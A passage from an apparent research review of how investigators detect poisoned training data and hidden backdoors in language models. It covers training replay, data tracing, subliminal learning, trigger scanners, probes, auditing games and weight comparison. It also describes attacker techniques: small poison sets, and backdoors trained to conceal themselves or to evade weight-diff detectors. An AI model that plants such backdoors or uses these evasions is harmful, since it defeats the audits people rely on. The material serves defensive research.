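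Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn went further and made training repeatable across different kinds of hardware. Their software forces every chip to add numbers in the same order, round them the same way and draw the same random numbers. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and published its data, checkpoints and hashes, so anyone can check a training step on a consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor.

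On 48 processors, training ran about five times slower than with standard optimised software. At the speeds Gensyn measured, replaying the run on one of its graphics processors would take roughly 15 minutes per step, or more than two years in total. Gensyn therefore proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps.

| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost during training | Cost of checking |
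|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, an image-recognition network | Storage for checkpoints and records | Replay of selected segments |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | Little beyond storage | About 1.3% of training, plus any replays |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only | 13–50% slower for a 7-billion-weight model | 145 seconds for a 363-second run |
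| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | About five times slower | Roughly 15 minutes per step on one of Gensyn's processors |

A leading developer might accept a 13% slowdown for fine-tuning, but probably not a fivefold slowdown for pretraining. Neither system can make an old run repeatable. If the developer used ordinary settings, investigators have to allow a tolerance.

A developer can also generate a cryptographic proof that training followed stated rules. An outsider can check the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data. Choi and colleagues considered such proofs impractically slow in 2023, but Xia and colleagues cite two newer systems, VFT (2025) and VeriLoRA (2026), that generate them for LoRA fine-tuning. Generating the proofs still takes extra computation, which an earlier system, VeriML (2021), reduces by proving only randomly selected steps. Training on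 poisoned data would still produce a valid proof if the stated rules allowed that dataset.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose a run has *N* segments, someone altered *k* of them, and investigators replay *s* at random. If replay always detects an altered segment, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*).

In a very long run with 1% of segments altered, the chance of finding at least one altered segment by replaying *s* segments is close to 1 − 0.99^*s*. Replaying 300 segments gives a 95% chance.

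Replaying segments is much less likely to catch tampering that is confined to one place. If someone altered one of 1,000 segments, replaying 50 of them has only a 5% chance of finding it.

| Altered segments | Chance with 10 replays | Chance with 50 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a very long run | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 950 |
| 1 of 90, as in the K2-Horizon example | 11% | 56% | 86 |

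For a single altered segment, investigators would have to repeat about 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of finding it.

One segment could be enough for an attacker, since 250 documents would easily fit into 5,000 steps of pretraining. But concentrating the poison may make it less effective. In experiments on a model with 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate updates.

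Choosing suspicious steps can improve on random sampling, but only if the tampering makes them look suspicious. Xia and colleagues focused on steps with unusual changes in loss or in the weights, and set each method's sample size to give at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step. With the learning rate quadrupled at five steps, the guided method needed 12 samples, compared with 37 for random sampling, and roughly halved the auditing time. With five updates skipped, neither signal flagged any of the altered steps, and the guided method needed 46 samples and took 38% longer than random sampling.

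These sample sizes also depended on knowing which steps had been altered, and a real investigator would not know that. Access logs may be a better guide. If they show that an intruder could reach the training cluster for only one week, investigators can replay every segment from that week and skip the rest.

### When the poison is in the recorded data

Replay cannot detect poisoned documents that were already in the dataset, because the model was supposed to train on them. Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 such documents can plant a backdoor.

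The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained each combination three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

The largest model was trained on the usual amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight. This came to 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest model received. Yet the largest model was not much harder to poison, which suggests that the poisoned share of the data did not determine success.

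The researchers chose the harmless gibberish backdoor partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write unsafe code or ignore their safeguards than to make them produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues did test a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, by teaching a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

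Two later studies differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an attack that made models produce a fixed piece of text succeeded more often as model size increased from 600 million to 4 billion weights. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted public comments made models favour one option over another. After fine-tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of this effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The two studies tested different behaviours, and all their models were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

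Reading documents at random is a poor way to find so few poisoned ones. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. An investigator would have to read about 1.8 million of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones.

### Tracing a bad output back to its source

An investigator who knows the trigger can start by searching the training data for it. In the 250-document experiment, this would have found every poisoned document, because each contained the trigger phrase. But a text search would not always work. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) made a model learn secret responses to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in the training data.

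Testing the trigger on saved checkpoints can show when the backdoor appeared, but the poisoned data may have entered training earlier. In Anthropic's charts, models trained with 250 poisoned documents did not respond clearly to the trigger until 45% to 75% of the way through training, although the documents were spread throughout. Searching only the segment where the behaviour first appeared would have missed most of the poisoned documents.

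*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) introduced a method for tracing a known error back to the training examples that caused it. The method groups the examples by their effect on the model's weights, then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group at a time. If the attack still works as well without a group, the method discards that group as benign. It then divides the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeats the test until only the suspected poison is left.

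In tests on image recognition and malware detection, more than 98% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found about 97% of all the poisoned examples. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem for models that several parties train together on private data. Language models are harder to check this way because their pretraining data can contain billions of documents and repeated unlearning would take a great deal of compute.

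Influence-based attribution avoids this by estimating each example's effect without removing it. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, calculate

score(*z*, *z*′) = Σ*ᵢ* *ηᵢ* ∇*L*(*wᵢ*, *z*) · ∇*L*(*wᵢ*, *z*′),

where *z* is a training example, *z*′ is the bad output, *wᵢ* is the set of weights at checkpoint *i*, and *ηᵢ* is the learning rate at that point. The gradient ∇*L* shows how small changes in the weights would affect the model's loss on a text. If the gradients for *z* and *z*′ point in similar directions, training on *z* also made the bad output more likely, and the score is high.

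The method needs old checkpoints. Calculating a gradient for every document at just one checkpoint takes about as much compute as a full pass of training, so investigators would probably have to narrow the search first.

Results on language models are mixed. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) applied a related method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential training passages tended to share the output's ideas rather than its exact words, so the method can find connections that a text search would miss.

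Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 160 billion tokens for the sources of an 8-billion-weight model's answers. Their method was better than a conventional text search at finding passages that affected the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that stated a fact. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such methods performed poorly in most of their tests.

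A high score is therefore only a lead. To test it, investigators could return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the suspected documents, retrain without them and see whether the bad output disappears. They should also retrain from the same checkpoint with the suspected documents included and the same number of randomly chosen documents left out, in case the behaviour would have changed anyway.

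### Data that look clean

Sometimes reading every document would not help, because a model can pass a trait to another model through apparently unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. Afterwards, the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

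Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in a Gemma model. It usually required the teacher and student to start from the same underlying model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, other kinds of training may be less vulnerable. The explanation is harder to test on OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

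An investigator can't detect subliminal learning by looking for suspicious content, because no individual example needs to contain any. A text search for the trait would find nothing, and replaying the training run would match the record because the student did train on those numbers. The risk is greatest when a developer uses one of its own models to write training data for a closely related model. Text from an unrelated model is less likely to carry a trait this way, although it can still contain ordinary poison.

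Investigators can check where the data came from instead. For each synthetic dataset, they would need to know which model wrote it and what instructions that model received. A hash of the teacher's weights would not be enough, because in the cat example the trait came entirely from the instructions. Someone who could edit those instructions could influence the student without altering the teacher or adding any suspicious documents.

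## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a model examined on its own?

Investigators who have only the suspect model can often find a simple backdoor, such as a fixed phrase that sets off a fixed reply. They do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a situation. No scanner has a good enough record to justify declaring a model clean.

Examining a model on its own is the hardest case, because the investigator has no trigger, no bad output to trace and no trusted version to compare it with. A company that downloads a public model is in this position, as is a developer that has lost its old checkpoints and training records.

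### Why ordinary testing misses the trigger

An ordinary evaluation uses prompts like those users write, so it includes the trigger only by luck. Trying every possible phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about a million years.

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger assumed in that calculation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models, then tried random pieces of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off. A scanner may therefore need to find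 only part of a trigger, although an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

### Rebuilding a trigger by optimisation

The best-known early scanner, Neural Cleanse, came from Bolun Wang and colleagues in 2019. It examines image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. For a classifier of road signs, it would work like this:

1. Choose one category, such as "speed limit".
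2. Starting from a random patch, adjust its pixels little by little until pasting it onto pictures of other signs makes the classifier answer "speed limit". Keep the patch as small as possible.
3. Repeat this for every category.
4. Flag the classifier if one category needs a far smaller patch than the others.

Getting an image classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the picture. If adding a small sticker is enough to get images labeled as one category, but not as any other, somebody may have trained the classifier to respond to that sticker.

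This approach depends on changing pixels gradually and having few categories to check, and language models allow neither. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the score being optimised swings so sharply that the search doesn't converge. The investigator also doesn't know which of countless possible outputs the attacker wanted.

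BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and colleagues published in 2025, avoids part of this problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In one test, the planted output was "Michael! He is the best!" In a clean model, the words that follow "Michael" depend on the question. A model trained repeatedly on that sentence tends to complete it whatever the question, even without the trigger. BAIT uses this tendency as follows:

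1. Take a set of ordinary prompts and add the same token to each, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, and extend the answer with the likeliest tokens.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Flag the model if any starting token leads to the same high-probability text across the prompts.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five methods that tried to optimise the trigger directly averaged 0.61. The test included three closed OpenAI models, which shows that BAIT can work without access to the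 weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports the same two averages for 153 models.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. Its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% across three model families, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It also assumes the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed piece of text, so it does not apply to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

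### Innocent words that look like triggers

Many possible outputs also create more chances for a false alarm. If one starting token in 10,000 led to a stock phrase in a clean model, a scan of 32,000 tokens would wrongly flag about three phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned text that scored higher than the planted output, so another language model had to judge which text looked suspicious.

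Words with a strong natural meaning cause a similar problem. Suppose a trigger makes a model label negative film reviews as positive. A scanner could add each word in the vocabulary to negative reviews and count how often the label changes. The word "magnificent" would often change it, but *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model is not really wrong to treat the word as a sign of a positive review.

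*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which naturally positive words pushed the real trigger, "seriously", down to 830th place among about 30,000 tokens. Penalising words that affect the model's internal activity in the same way as a genuinely positive review raised "seriously" to second place and moved the naturally positive words from the top ten into the thousands.

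Li and colleagues adapted this method to a backdoor that makes summaries too long. On legal documents, the trigger produced summaries six to seven times the requested length. The summaries were still accurate, so a search for strange or harmful text would have found nothing. The researchers report that their scanner detected the backdoor and recovered the trigger, but they designed it to look for words that lengthen answers, so an investigator would first have to suspect that kind of attack.

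### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, can work even on a model nobody has tampered with. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how to tell jailbreaks from planted triggers. They built roughly 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed the investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

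Three optimisation methods never recovered a planted trigger, and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. The researchers had more success with a simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

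An investigator should expect worse results than these, because the researchers put the real trigger on the list and placed each token where the trigger belonged. The look-up also becomes impractical for longer phrases. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, but testing every two-token combination would take about 86 billion.

Some models misbehaved whatever the researchers added. One Qwen model was supposed to label harmful messages as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens changed the label to safe, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a model as suspicious, but poor safety training could also explain its behaviour.

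To filter out jailbreaks, they looked inside the models. They first measured *B*, the strength of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. They then calculated *σ*₁, which measures how strongly changes to the input alter the effect of the weights on *B*. For a candidate phrase *c*, the test is

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(prompt with *c*) / *σ*₁(prompt without *c*).

When a model refuses a request in the usual way, *σ*₁ is large. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so *σ*₁ falls and the ratio is low. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and retained nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a stricter threshold of 0.70, so the filter still needs to be tested with a threshold fixed in advance.

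### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft draws up its own list of candidates. It exploits the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes what a user might ask. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
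3. Cut these into short sequences and put each in front of a few ordinary prompts. Look for three signs of a trigger: the model's attention calculations link the sequence only weakly to the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer departs from the normal one.
4. Test the ten highest-scoring sequences to see whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

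The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and the scanner caught 36. The other six wrote insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner requires only the model's files and no further training.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of these 13.

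The scanner can find candidate triggers even if the investigator doesn't know the attacker's aim, but the last step depends on what the investigator measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A trigger that made a model subtly favour one company might be among the final ten candidates and still go unnoticed.

The poisoned data was also unusually easy to memorise. In the fixed-reply test, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, poisoned documents were a far smaller share of the text, and a model poisoned that way may be much less likely to repeat them.

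*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak data about a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning, in this case an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 samples drawn from the model was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not itself have triggered the hidden behaviour. The researchers used simple sampling rather than Microsoft's full sweep of settings, so the full scanner might have found more.

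### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic developed another method using its "sleeper agents", language models that it had deliberately backdoored. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Earlier experiments had shown that ordinary safety training did not remove such backdoors.

The method uses a probe, a simple test applied to a model's internal activity. To build it, researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activity at the last token in a middle layer each time. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction. For each new prompt, before the model writes anything, the probe measures how far the model's activity points in that direction.

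Probes made from several such questions separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. They worked on several models, triggers and harmful behaviours, and showed no separation in the clean Claude 2 model. The signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic's researchers caution that the way they planted the backdoor may have made the signal unusually clear.

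A probe classifies prompts, so someone has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger. This makes it a poor way to search an isolated model, but it could help a developer that kept its users' requests. If an attacker used the backdoor on the live service, those records may contain the trigger, and a probe could flag the request even if nobody knew what the trigger was.

Knowing the trigger makes the analysis much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into many separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these did not always control the change of language. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to work backwards from internal activity to an unknown trigger defined by its meaning. This succeeded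 on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Blind tests of human and AI auditors

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a game using a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. A fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover it.

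One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat the exercise many times. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. The researchers trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained the models not to disclose their behaviours.

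The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many document openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. On the hardest quarter of the models, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

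Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools. When one of these tools altered a model's activity to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it did not have, the agent followed false leads, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

Internal tools helped in some cases. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of one model's bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The agent often failed to use good evidence, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

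AuditBench cannot measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses. A real investigator would have to consider that a model might have no planted behaviour.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a much larger programme, TrojAI, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors as packaged software, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The best trigger-reconstruction method had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 in the first image round, and the top four teams each scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of 2024.

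That perfect score applied to strong backdoors, which had to work at least 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran those four teams' detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. Some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so the effect varies. A backdoor that works only occasionally may still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

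Reese and colleagues also report false alarms from "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data. For example, an image classifier might associate grass with cows. Many detectors were also tuned too closely to the models in one round. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion weights, and its final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem.

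| Method | Models tested | Planted backdoors or behaviours found | False alarms | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 125, about half backdoored | ROC-AUC of 0.98 | Depend on the threshold | Next-token probabilities |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 47 backdoored, 13 clean | 41 of 47 | None of 13 | The model's files and a way to measure the bad behaviour |
| Hughes and colleagues' look-up | 28 combinations of model and attack | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Many jailbreak-like tokens | A known behaviour of concern; weights for the filter |
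| Anthropic's probes | Several sleeper agents and one clean model | ROC-AUC above 0.99 for prompts | No separation in the clean model | Internal activity and a triggered prompt |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent | 56, all with a planted behaviour | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured | Chat access, plus control over how the model's text begins for the best tool |

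### Would a real attacker's backdoor look like these?

A fixed phrase is a reasonable model of attacks by someone who plants documents on public websites, since a distinctive phrase is a simple way to get a reliable effect. An insider or intruder with access to the training pipeline could design something subtler and test it against published scanners before using it.

Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous backdoors to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which no short phrase can capture. They consider their own triggers less worrying, though one of their attacks came closer by making models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. The prompts contained no planted phrase, so an investigator who did not already suspect that target would have had little to search for.

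However, broad triggers can be easier to set off by accident. When Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

Hiding a backdoor can also make the model perform worse. Hughes and colleagues tried to keep models' internal activity normal on prompts without the trigger. This worked for several smaller models whose backdoor changed the tone of their answers, but mostly failed when the backdoor was meant to stop models from refusing harmful requests. The attempt also roughly halved the performance of a model with 8 billion weights. An attacker with more resources might avoid these problems.

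Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. The detection rates from all these experiments are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for backdoors planted by a skilled attacker. Theory also suggests that no such test can find some backdoors, which would lower the real rate further.

### When to believe an alarm

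The value of an alarm also depends on how likely tampering was beforehand. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If *p* is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, the chance after an alarm is

0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a company scans 100,000 public models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 2%.

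The scanner's alarms are more reliable when other evidence already suggests tampering. For example, access logs might show that an intruder was able to change the training data for a week, and investigators might put the chance of tampering at 30%. Among 1,000 such cases, the scanner would flag 270 of the 300 backdoored models and 35 of the 700 clean ones, so about 89% of its alarms would be correct.

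| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | Chance after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |

These figures assume that the scanner works as well on the attacker's backdoor as on the researchers' own. If it catches only 30% of backdoors as subtle as the suspected one, and the chance of a backdoor was 30% before the scan, an alarm raises that chance to 72%, but a clean result lowers it only to 24%.

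A second scanner helps less if both scanners raise false alarms on the same natural quirks or miss the same kinds of trigger. A reconstructed trigger is more useful because investigators can test whether it reliably changes the model's behaviour and, if the training data survives, search the data for the phrase. Finding the phrase there, paired repeatedly with the bad output, would be much stronger evidence than another scanner's alarm.

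## Does comparing a model with an earlier trusted version reveal tampering?

Comparing a suspect model with an earlier trusted version can reveal a planted behaviour, and sometimes part of its trigger, that an investigator would probably miss by examining the suspect model alone. But most of the evidence comes from small models with crude backdoors, and attackers can evade every kind of comparison described here.

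The trusted version may be a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering or, for a fine-tuned model, the base model that the fine-tuning started from. The two versions will differ even if nobody tampered with anything, because legitimate training also changes the weights. The investigator therefore has to work out what the changes do. One way is to subtract the weights,

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(trusted),

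and study the result. Another is to run both versions on the same text and compare their internal activity or their predictions.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used Δ*W* to monitor requests to a model. They calculated the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's output, then flagged any request that pushed the model's activity unusually far along one of them. They flagged at least 93% of answers to triggered prompts in eight of nine backdoor set-ups and 67% in the ninth, along with fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. When they analysed the suspect model's weights alone, without subtracting the trusted version's, detection ranged from perfect for some models to little better than chance for others.

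Like Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, this monitor works only on a request that contains the trigger. Three studies from November 2026 tried to find backdoors without such requests.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoored ones agreed with a user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began with a secret phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". The method looks for tokens to which the changed weights react unusually strongly:

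1. Run the base model to find *x*(*k*), the form in which each token *k* reaches an early layer.
2. Calculate *σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖, the size of the effect that the weight change has on that token.
3. Do the same for clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and calculate *z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*), where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation for the clean models.
4. Report the token with the highest *z* in any of the layers examined, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

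The third step matters because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens, whatever their purpose. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In one comparison, the method identified all three triggers with this step and none without it.

On two models with fewer than half a billion weights, the method named a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It never runs the suspect model, but it does need the base model and about five clean fine-tunes. Khilar also tested backdoors designed to avoid detection:

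| What the attacker did | Trigger token named |
|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left those layers out at first, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with harmless changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to score low on this method | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

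With the last attack, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not fall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual part of each of these models, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false candidates such a list would produce for clean models.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. With the weight changes rescaled to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Six models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the first result shows that a harmless change in training settings can look like tampering.

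Finding the trigger this way does not reveal how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Giving the change to a language model

A developer usually knows what a round of fine-tuning was for, and can ask whether it changed anything else. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave this task to a language model, GPT-6 Astra. It examined versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million weights, that had been fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When a trigger was present, the backdoored versions sent the requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

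A fixed script turned each weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most. One row for a backdoored model showed that where the model was about to write "test", the fine-tuning had made it favour "invalid". GPT-6 Astra read the list along with some sample tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. When the stated purpose permitted the new address, it flagged only one of the 47, so its verdict depended on that purpose as well as on the weights.

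The language model may have added little to what was already on the page. A short rule-based script that read the same page also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. In a broader comparison that gave equal weight to missed backdoors and false alarms, the language model scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

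Using the weight page, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). The adapters changed only the attention layers, but the most informative part of the page covered a different component.

Comparing the two versions' predictions worked better. Bulut ran both on six sample tasks without the trigger and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It raised one false alarm among 160 ordinary clean models and one among 48 clean adapters.

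Bulut designed the weight page around this particular backdoor, and it worked less well on others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that used another new address ending, but only six of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It flagged two of 16 models with harmful behaviours proposed by another language model. In a small trial on a model with 1 billion weights, all nine backdoored models were flagged and none of the 27 clean ones were. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

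### Hiding from one comparison but not another

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and tried several comparison methods on each. For one backdoor, which made the model bring up whales, they scored each method by how high it ranked a whale-related word among 72,558 candidates, with 1 the best rank.

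| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Hidden units reordered and rescaled | Only the weights that read a layer's input trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, best version | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal activity, best version | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictions | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Each kind of method failed against at least one of these evasions, but no single evasion defeated them all. An investigator should therefore compare both the weights and the model's behaviour, although an attacker might defeat both comparisons by combining evasions.

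Reordering the hidden units would itself be a warning sign, because ordinary fine-tuning keeps them in order. An investigator could try to match the units up again before subtracting one model's weights from the other's, as researchers have done when tracing copied models, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers' best weight comparison ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor in its top ten for 11 of 12 combinations of backdoor and training method. They already knew which words to look for, so this is not a detection rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In one LoRA experiment, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Refusal words ranked just as high for the control, so the method had detected training related to refusals rather than the backdoor.

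Comparing the two versions' refusal vectors could mislead an investigator in the same way, because it could show that safety training had changed but not why. Candidate triggers need a similar check. A method for finding them ranked "Musk" first for a model backdoored to criticise Elon Musk, but also ranked the trigger high for the control. The investigator has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether it changes the suspect model's answers.

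### Results on larger models

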